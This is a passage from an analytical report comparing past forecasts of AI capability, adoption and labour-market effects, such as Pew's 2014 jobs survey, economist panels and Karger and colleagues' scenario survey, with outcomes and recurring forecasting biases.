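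The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a forecasting round held in April and May 2026. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the round opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the round closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

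In the same round, experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, and superforecasters gave 2047. The panel defines this as an AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), which puts even odds in the late 2050s.

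Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, compared its early forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, while AI experts were closer but still too slow. Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. His own forecasts were bolder than the panel's and still mostly too low:

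| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, above most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most panellists: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Working tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
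| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the famous problems by the end of 2027. The panel's median expert was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

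Todd chose the questions and did the grading himself, and 18 months of unusually fast progress would make almost any cautious forecaster look bad. But his ranking of the groups agrees with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters also gave lower odds than experts to the results AI went on to achieve. The AI Digest survey complicates his claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress. Its respondents correctly expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Months later, most of the expert panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Enthusiasts who followed the field closely did better on this question than the credentialed experts, though they would probably have done worse in a period of slow progress.

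### Benchmark scores and paid work

A correct forecast of a benchmark score predicts only performance on that benchmark, which may cover little of a job. Lease checkers are an example. A test made of rental contracts could show that software finds unlawful clauses as well as a person does, but it would measure few of the occupation's 20 tasks and would leave out others, such as calming an angry tenant.

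Even tests designed to resemble real work leave out much of it. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. SWE-Bench Verified consists of small fixes in a single programming language. Models can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument, without the proof a mathematician would need. Comparing OSWorld scores over time can also mislead, because its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

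Time horizons relate more closely to paid work because they measure a task's difficulty by the hours a skilled person needs to do it, but they depend heavily on the success rate. In early 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but the record at 80% success was still 1.5 hours in April. The 80% figure matters more to an employer who cannot easily check the result. The longest horizons are also uncertain, because METR has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate.

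The AI Digest respondents were about right on most benchmarks but underestimated AI revenue by almost half. This suggests that forecasters who predict benchmarks correctly do not always overestimate AI's economic importance. It also suggests that benchmarks do not always overstate AI's abilities, since customers do not spend billions on systems that can only pass tests. But revenue depends on adoption as well as capability, and a company may pay for a tool that speeds up its staff without being able to do anyone's job. The panel's definition of general intelligence is a much fairer test of whether AI can do paid office work, but no forecast that uses it has come due.

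### Near-term accuracy and distant dates

There is little evidence that policymakers can identify which forecasters to trust about 2040 by checking who was right about 2025. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. Nobody knows the answers for 2100, so this result does not show that accurate forecasters are bad at long-range forecasts. But picking the most accurate people would not resolve the dispute over long-term risks, because they disagree with one another about as much as everyone else does.

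The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that people may expect rapid gains on tests and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the tests measure little of what matters.

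Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over the short term also do so over the long term. The 2016 survey now allows a small test within one panel. Its forecasts for the first six years were right in total, but two of its most distant forecasts, on mathematics, missed by decades, which no one could have predicted from the panel's early accuracy.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Such tournaments would quickly show when a group falls behind, as the superforecasters did. The next long-range results are due in 2030, when more of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence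 exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

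## Expert forecasts of jobs, wages and growth

Few expert forecasts about employment have reached their target dates. The largest set comes from 2014, when the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked technologists and analysts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

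### Scoring the Pew forecast

The respondents were not a random sample. Pew invited prominent commentators on technology and people whose earlier predictions it had found insightful, and those invited chose whether to answer. It also wrote to mailing lists, and the ones named in Pew Research Center (2014) served mainly internet researchers, political scientists and sociologists rather than labour economists.

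American figures support the 52% who answered no. Unemployment was about 6% in mid-2014 and 4.4% in September 2025, and the country gained over 15 million jobs between those dates. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2025) reports that job advertisements in November 2025 were 3.4% above their pre-pandemic level. Many who answered yes had feared that large numbers of people would become unemployable, which did not happen.

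These figures can't settle the question, because Pew asked about technology's net effect on employment, while population growth and the recovery from the 2008 recession also added jobs. Pew also didn't specify a country or ask for probabilities. Treated as a 48% forecast, the split gets a Brier score of 0.23 if the true answer is no and 0.27 if it is yes, about as good as a coin toss either way. John Markoff, then a New York Times writer, complained that Pew had left out the answer he believed in, "too hard to predict".

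The respondents' reasons are easier to check than their votes. Among those who answered no, the argument that change would take time held up best. Jari Arkko of Ericsson expected some of the technologies to spread slowly, and David Clark of MIT doubted that autonomous devices would be truly autonomous by 2025. They were broadly right about robots and vehicles, although Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver by then. The argument that earlier waves of technology had not reduced employment also fits the employment totals. But several respondents thought that machines would not manage creative work or problem-solving, and language models were doing both by 2025. One retired EU official expected AI to remain a niche that did not affect most people.

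Those who answered yes were right that automation would move from factories into offices. Mike Roberts, an internet pioneer, thought digital stand-ins for people would have "substantial work capability" within years, not decades, and AI agents now finish long software tasks alone. This group was less accurate about timing and details. Robert Cannon, an internet lawyer, believed IBM's Watson was already replacing researchers. Jerry Michalski, a consultant, listed editing as safe work, along with gardening and babysitting.

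Even the 52% expected robots and software to have substantially taken over many existing jobs by 2025. Few occupations had changed that much by then, so many of these forecasters were probably right about employment partly because they had overestimated how much machines would take over.

### Polls of leading economists

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with various statements. In 2014, more than three quarters agreed that automation had not historically reduced US employment, according to Washington Examiner's *Economists*. They were more divided on whether information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages. A third agreed, 28% were uncertain and just under a fifth disagreed.

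In September 2017 a panel of American economists considered a forecast that robots and AI were likely to increase substantially the number of long-term unemployed people in advanced countries if job training and labour-market institutions stayed the same. Borland reports in *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'* that 38% agreed, 29% were uncertain and 21% disagreed. Australian economists answered the same question about their own country, and only 18% agreed. Borland suggests the results differed because more of the Americans took the condition about training seriously, and because Australia had not recently been through anything like the Great Recession.

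Long-term unemployment has not risen much in the United States since then. About 1.7 million Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks in September 2017, and about 1.8 million in September 2025, when the labour force was larger. The 38% were not strictly wrong, because the statement gave no date or threshold for "substantially", and training and institutions changed.

In May 2026 the panel considered the statement that AI would substantially raise unemployment rates in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. Economists may have become less sure since 2017, but the two polls are hard to compare because the 2026 statement has a time limit and no condition about training, and the 2026 results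 give more weight to economists who felt more confident.

The panel was more willing to predict harm to wages. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13% disagreed.

Some panellists thought unemployment was the wrong measure. Erik Hurst wrote, in a comment published with the Clark Center's poll results, that technologies that displace labour have historically reduced participation rather than raised unemployment. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Someone who loses a job and stops looking lowers this rate but does not count as unemployed. Robert Shimer had made a similar point in the Clark Center's 2017 poll. A forecast of steady unemployment could therefore come true even if millions of people stopped working.

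### Growth and participation under three AI scenarios

Karger and colleagues asked respondents for numerical forecasts rather than whether they agreed with statements, and used labour force participation as their main measure of AI's effect on work. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. Nobel laureates and other famous economists were invited, but only two of them are in the final sample. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers.

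Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI could do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
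| Rapid | Better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal or clerk; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. Respondents then forecast the American economy using all their beliefs about AI, and again assuming each of the three scenarios. The table shows each group's median overall forecast, followed by its median forecast assuming rapid progress.

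| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 2.8% / 4.5% |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% / 59.1% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.6% |
| Participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% / 55.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

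The overall forecasts for 2030 are close to recent figures. GDP grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and labor force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. But the economists' growth forecast is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the same years. Their participation forecast for 2050 is almost four percentage points below the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of about 62%.

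Economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress but still expect ordinary growth, because they expect growth to differ little between the scenarios. Their median forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the probability of each scenario gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise the result only to 2.6%.

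Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would eliminate around 10 million jobs by 2050. Economists expect labor force participation of 55% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow progress, and Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. With about 270 million American adults, that is about 11 million people, which they round down. The estimate depends heavily on how far participation would fall without much AI. Using the Congressional Budget Office's projection as the baseline instead would give about 19 million.

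Economists expect most of these people to leave the labour force. Their median forecast for unemployment under rapid progress is 6% in both 2030 and 2050, well below the 10% to 20% that Amodei warned of. The AI specialists expect 8% in 2050. The economists are very uncertain about participation, with a typical 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for 2050 under rapid progress.

Most of the economists also expected employment to grow by 2030 in personal care and health, and to fall among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Their forecasts had no visible relation to the exposure scores that Eloundou and her co-authors produced for language models. This doesn't show that either set of judgements is wrong, because employment also depends on demand.

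### Disagreement over AI progress and over its effects

A common explanation for economists' caution is that they expect weaker AI than technologists do. Karger and colleagues examined whether beliefs about AI progress also explain why economists disagree with one another. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and pooled the results. They then split the total variance, a measure of spread, with a standard formula:

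Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is the outcome, such as GDP growth, and S is the scenario. The first term is the spread that would remain if everyone knew the scenario, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing it. Each term is split again into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
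|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree far more about what AI will do to the economy than about how fast it will improve. Each economist's own uncertainty is even larger than the disagreement among them. Most would be unsure about growth even if they knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2030.

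The method understates disagreement over AI progress because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement between economists about which of those is more likely therefore appears as disagreement about AI's effects. A rough calculation suggests that this matters little. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate progress changes expected growth by about 0.26 points. By comparison, the disagreement in the table's second row corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 points between the upper and lower quarters of economists.

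Respondents may also have interpreted the same label differently. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents whose written reasons departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. A bigger limit is that the result describes only disagreement within the sample, so it can't explain why these economists differ from the heads of AI companies, whose beliefs about progress may be more extreme than those of anyone surveyed.

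### When these forecasts can be scored

The growth forecast covers the average from 2025 to 2029, so the last figure will be available in early 2030, along with the participation rate for the start of that year. Even an accurate growth forecast would be little evidence of skill, because it is almost the same as assuming no change. The four groups' medians are also within 0.1 points of each other, so the outcome cannot show which group knew more.

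The scenario probabilities can be checked at the end of 2030. Respondents were forecasting which scenario description a panel of experts would choose as the best match. Only the forecasts conditional on the chosen scenario can then be tested, and those for 2050 not until that year.

A small set of forecasts can be checked on 31 December 2026. Economists gave the United States a 15% chance of adopting a very large federal AI research programme by then, 10% for a large retraining scheme, and less than 1% for either a universal basic income or a job guarantee. These forecasts test the economists' political judgement more than their knowledge of economics.

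Two early signs suggest that the forecasters underestimated the technology and its use. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of day-long freelance software jobs in 2030. By early 2026, the best model could already complete test tasks of about 12 hours half the time, although test tasks are tidier than freelance work and the scenario also covers robots. Economists also expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 3.4% in 2024. Todd's comparison put a similar measure at 5.7% by the end of 2025. If that measure keeps rising at the same pace, it will pass 10% around the end of 2027.

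### Forecasts that come due sooner

Several newer forecasts have clearer resolution criteria or earlier dates. These were the latest values in early December 2026:

| Forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Metaculus: change in US employment since 2025 | +1% in 2027, −0.5% in 2030, −4% in 2035 |
| Indeed's economists: US unemployment | 4.4% in December 2026 and in June 2027 |
| Indeed's economists: job advertisements on Indeed | Down 1.4% from June 2026 to June 2027 |
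| Expert panel: share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with no more than a year's experience | About 7% in 2026 and 2030, 7.8% in 2040 |

The employment forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combine the predictions of anyone who signs up, including five professionals whom Metaculus chose for their accuracy. Metaculus will check the forecasts against an annual BLS survey of jobs by occupation. Some forecasts differ from the exposure scores. Forecasters expect robots to reduce the number of warehouse workers by 2035, although those workers have low scores. They expect only a mild decline for teachers, who have high scores, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They also expect unemployment among new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035.

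Metaculus attributes most of the fall in employment its forecasters expect to AI, because BLS projects growth of about 3% over the decade, seven points above the Metaculus forecast. But BLS's projection for 2014–24 was too low by more than six points, so an ordinary forecasting error could hide an AI effect of this size or create a false one. For a better test, Metaculus has asked its forecasters what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving, and it plans to publish the comparison.

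Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job-search company Indeed, surveyed 120 economists and other labour-market experts in July 2026. Their unemployment forecast will be the first to reach its target date, and it looks too high. The rate was 4.2% at the time of the survey and 4% in November, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. By September, the labour economist Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence that the year's recovery had regained momentum. The forecast for job advertisements was more accurate at first. KPMG's *Labor market holds steady* (2026) described them in September as flat for almost a year.

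Indeed also asked its panel whether AI would help or harm employment over the next year, and 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% a net gain and 13% neither. Nobody can score these answers, for the same reason nobody can fully score Pew's. Software development ranked near the top of both the expected losers and the expected winners. The panel agreed more on pay, with 57% expecting AI to push down graduates' wages and 34% expecting this for workers without degrees.

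The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel answered the question on junior hiring in late 2025. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, beginners made up 15% of new hires in both 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expects no recovery, while superforecasters expect 10% by 2040. Some of the experts blamed the low share on the wider economy rather than AI. The 2026 figure should be available soon, but it won't show whether companies are hiring more or fewer beginners, because the share would stay at 7% even if they doubled all their hiring.

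### Two readings of economists' caution

Economists' own explanation is that technology spreads slowly. In written comments, respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also expected shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars to hold back growth. One Metaculus forecaster gives the example of photograph processing workers, whose number took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made most of their work unnecessary. The evidence since 2022 fits this explanation so far, as AI has improved rapidly without an abrupt change in national employment.

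The other reading is that economists stick to past trends. The survey's web page displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public gave nearly identical growth forecasts, as one would expect if the same chart had influenced them all. New information about AI also seems to have had little effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts hardly differed.

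Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect near-normal growth until 2030, but a weaker reason for the 2050 forecasts. The economists were told to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030, yet they expected growth of only 3.5% and unemployment of 6% in 2050. Electricity took about two decades or longer to raise productivity, but factories had to be rebuilt around it, whereas much AI software runs on equipment that offices already own. The economists could still be right for other reasons, for example if a few tasks that only people can do hold back everything else.

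Economists can also be seriously concerned even when their median forecast is moderate. In July 2026 more than 200 economists signed a statement called "We Must Act Now", according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). Taken together, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study put the chance of labour force participation falling below 45% by 2050 at about one in seven if progress is rapid. Such a fall would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labour force.

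The next few years should help show which explanation is better. If AI assists with far more than 10% of working hours by 2030 and growth stays near 2.5%, economists will have underestimated adoption but correctly predicted its effect on growth. If growth rises well above 3%, the better explanation will be that they relied too heavily on past trends.

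## Errors that recur across the forecasts and their likely causes

The target dates of most of the economists' numerical forecasts have not yet passed, but enough of the other forecasts have reached theirs to allow a comparison. The table gives the typical error of each kind of forecast and the strength of the evidence for that error.

| Kind of forecast | What forecasters predicted | Typical error | Strength of the evidence |
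|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkers and panels, 1960s–1990s | Machines able to do any work; mass displacement | Too fast on both | Moderate: clear misses, but people remember the famous ones |
| Official job projections | Employment in each occupation | Too little change in the mix of jobs; totals too high in some decades and too low in others | Strong: complete sets over decades |
| Whole jobs at risk | What technology could replace and, in places, what it soon would | Replacement too fast; creative work too late | Moderate: several tests, but no fixed date |
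| Exposure scores for language models | Which work AI could affect | No dated forecast to miss; a fair guide to use and a poor one to net employment | Weak on jobs |
| Employer surveys | Machines' share of the work; firms using AI; headcount | Share of work too fast; number of firms too slow; headcount not due | Moderate on adoption, none yet on headcount |
| Technology leaders | Products, adoption and job losses | Too fast | Weak: mostly famous cases |
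| AI researchers and tournaments | Milestones and test scores | Right on average for 2016–23; mostly too slow in forecasts made since 2021 | Strong on direction, though many misses share one cause |
| Expert forecasts of the economy | Jobs, wages and growth | Net job loss by 2025 probably too pessimistic; the rest not due | Weak |

### How well the main pattern holds

Machines are often said to have recently improved faster than forecasters expected, while adoption and job losses have come more slowly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites a version of this view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models have become more impressive at the rate the boldest forecasters predicted, but more useful only at the rate the cautious ones predicted.

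Forecasts of software's capabilities made since about 2021 have tended to be too low. For example, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

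Older capability forecasts, such as Simon's, more often predicted progress sooner than it came, and so have many forecasts about robots and driverless cars. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and expected this to reach 40% within five years. Nobody has measured this share, but 40% looks too high for 2023, when chatbots still made frequent mistakes and robots could do little outside factories and warehouses.

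Forecasters underestimated how many firms would use AI, how many hours of work it would assist with and how much customers would pay for it. But they overestimated how much of the work machines would take over, as did employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum. Both errors can occur together because a firm can buy an AI subscription in a day but may need years to reorganise a department around it.

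Forecasts of large overall job losses have most consistently overestimated how quickly jobs would disappear. Forecasts for single occupations have done so less consistently, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected growth for many occupations that then shrank. The evidence comes mostly from the United States in decades when its economy usually grew, so it contains few independent tests.

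### Whether the job losses are only late

Some forecasters accept that the job losses have not arrived but think they are only delayed. A chart by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduces the debate to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong the forces that create new jobs will be. Amodei and Altman are among "the alarmed", who expect reliable AI soon and weak job creation. The investor Marc Andreessen is among "the excited", who also expect reliable AI soon but think it will create plenty of work. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are among "the patient", who expect slower change. Low unemployment in 2026 fits the excited and patient views equally well, and it cannot refute the alarmed view until the dates in those forecasts have passed.

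Office work provides the best evidence that some forecasts were early rather than wrong. Leontief and Duchin expected the clerical share of American employment to fall steeply by 2000, and it didn't. But the number of office-support jobs then fell from about 23 million in 2000 to about 18.5 million in 2023, so they were right about the direction and about two decades early. Total employment grew by more than 20 million over the same years, so allowing for delay supports their forecast for clerical work but would not support a forecast of mass unemployment.

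The fall in hiring of young people since 2022 could be an early stage of a larger loss, because firms can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. In radiology, however, demand for staff kept growing, which is evidence against assuming that losses must follow. Anyone who defends a failed forecast as merely early should give a new date, so that the forecast can still be proved wrong.

### Tasks, jobs and new work

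Forecasters who assume that employers will use a machine as soon as it can do a job will predict job losses too early. Confusion between capability and adoption is hard to prevent. A 2023 survey of AI researchers included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suspect that some respondents still thought about adoption when a question mentioned occupations. This confusion can't explain Musk's robotaxi forecast, which failed because Tesla's cars could not yet drive without supervision, or why executives underestimated how many firms would use AI.

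Treating a job as a single task also leads to errors. Hinton focused on reading scans and overlooked the rest of a radiologist's work. It is less clear how much this mistake inflated Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, because Coelli and Borland doubt that differences in tasks explain most of the fall to 9% in later estimates. Forecasters can also rely too much on the tasks that humans still do. In Imas's example, years of stable employment could end suddenly once a firm automates the last of those tasks.

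Forecasters can list the existing jobs a machine threatens but not the occupations nobody has invented yet, and they often leave out the extra demand that lower prices bring. Leontief and Duchin's estimate of 20 million fewer workers left out that demand by design. Counting new work removes this bias, but forecasters then have to guess how much new work there will be. Pew asked about the balance of jobs lost and created, and 48% of respondents still expected a net loss. The World Economic Forum also counts both, and its net figure has changed sign three times. Past job creation is also an uncertain guide if AI can do much of the new work.

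### Specialists and their own technology

People who work on a technology may notice its possibilities before its practical problems. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examined large surveys of technology experts in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Respondents who rated themselves as top experts in a field tended to be too optimistic about it. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it. Many of the developments in the surveys were probably still in the future when he wrote, so the study is better evidence of specialists' greater optimism than of their lower accuracy.

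The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, climate specialists were further off than superforecasters on both green hydrogen and carbon removal. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On AI tests, the specialists were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but they were closer to the truth because AI advanced quickly, while green hydrogen and carbon removal stalled.

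Experts sometimes expect automation to advance more slowly than non-experts do. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked when computers would have an even chance of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2061 and 2065 for two groups of AI and robotics experts, and 2039 for non-experts. But the non-experts were online readers of an article about a program that had beaten poker professionals, so they may have been unusually impressed by AI.

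### Commercial interest and the choice of respondents

A company that sells AI can benefit from large claims about it. The Economist, cited in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the boldest forecasts are partly motivated by marketing. Tichy's study offers some support, because top experts in business had a stronger optimism bias than those in universities or government. The desire for a reputation may have a similar effect, since a bold forecast attracts more attention than a cautious one.

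People who work in the AI industry do not seem to share their executives' bold forecasts. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, slightly more than the 20 or so expected by chance. About a quarter of the industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies.

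Forecasters can also give too much weight to companies' interests. Epoch AI found that many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the hacking test, because the scores would bring closer scrutiny. Developers reported them anyway, which is one reason the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Who makes the forecasts also matters, because people with strong views may be more likely to publish a forecast or answer a survey. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* describes a 1973 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 63 experts when machines would reach an adult human level. Seventeen said within 20 years, 20 said 50 years and 26 said longer. Simon had made his 20-year forecast only eight years earlier, so the field as a whole may have been much more cautious than its most famous forecaster. Gruetzemacher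 and colleagues later found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner, and with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences.

The research group AI Impacts, which runs the large surveys of AI researchers, received answers from only 15% of the people it contacted in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers worry the group's funding and the framing of its questions biased the results towards alarm.

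AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey against concerns about response bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher and expected human-level AI earlier, so a fuller sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences in opinion between those who responded and those who did not.

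### Headlines that drop the conditions

Many retellings turned Frey and Osborne's 47% into a forecast of lost jobs, and journalists stretched Amodei's claim about entry-level office jobs to cover all office jobs. Research groups can also drop qualifications when they summarize their own work. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to a blog post that described superforecasters as "bullish" about AI beating their forecasting benchmark, and argues that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute.

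When journalists leave out a forecast's conditions, the forecast seems bolder than it was, which exaggerates how often forecasters were wrong. Some authors are partly to blame, including Frey and Osborne, who wrote that computers would replace many jobs "relatively soon". Other forecasts were wrong even as originally written, such as the World Economic Forum's, which overestimated machines' share of working hours.

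### Extrapolating from too short or too long a past

A short run of data can make a temporary change look permanent. "The Triple Revolution" treated a few years of unemployment above 5% as the start of a new era, shortly before unemployment fell to 3.5%. The ten-year trend that BLS used as a benchmark for 2014–24 included a deep recession, so the trend badly underestimated construction jobs.

Forecasters who rely on a long historical record can miss a recent acceleration. Economists who expect AI to spread as electricity did may be making this mistake, though the evidence so far mostly favours them. Extrapolating in a straight line causes a similar problem. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete has just risen from half an hour to one hour in four months. If it grows by another half hour every four months, it will reach two and a half hours in a year, but if it doubles every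 four months, it will reach eight.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness". Its example is a draft paper in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that growth in the length of tasks AI could complete was about to level off. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, a summary of an essay by Scott Alexander, lists similar mistakes, such as official forecasts that underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. Every such trend must end eventually, but a forecaster who does not know when has little reason to predict that it will end in the current year.

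Forecasts that extrapolate exponential growth can also be too low. Many AI Digest respondents expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in 2025, in line with past growth, but it grew about 4.8-fold, according to Epoch AI.

Some tasks have no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do with minimal competence, but that reasoning from first principles is much better for tasks it can't yet do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned from first principles in 1999, when he estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, extended the trend in computing power and predicted human-level AI in 2029. That year has not yet arrived, but his prediction now looks far more plausible than the experts' median dates in the 2060s. Still, one well-known example is weak support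 for the method, since other first-principles forecasts may have failed and been forgotten.

The distinction also helps explain the 2016 survey's worst errors, which were in mathematics. AI could do almost no research-level mathematics then, so respondents had no scores to extrapolate from.

### Tasks in 45 years, jobs in 122

In the 2016 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents, whose combined answers reached 50% only after 122 years, when machines would be able to do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

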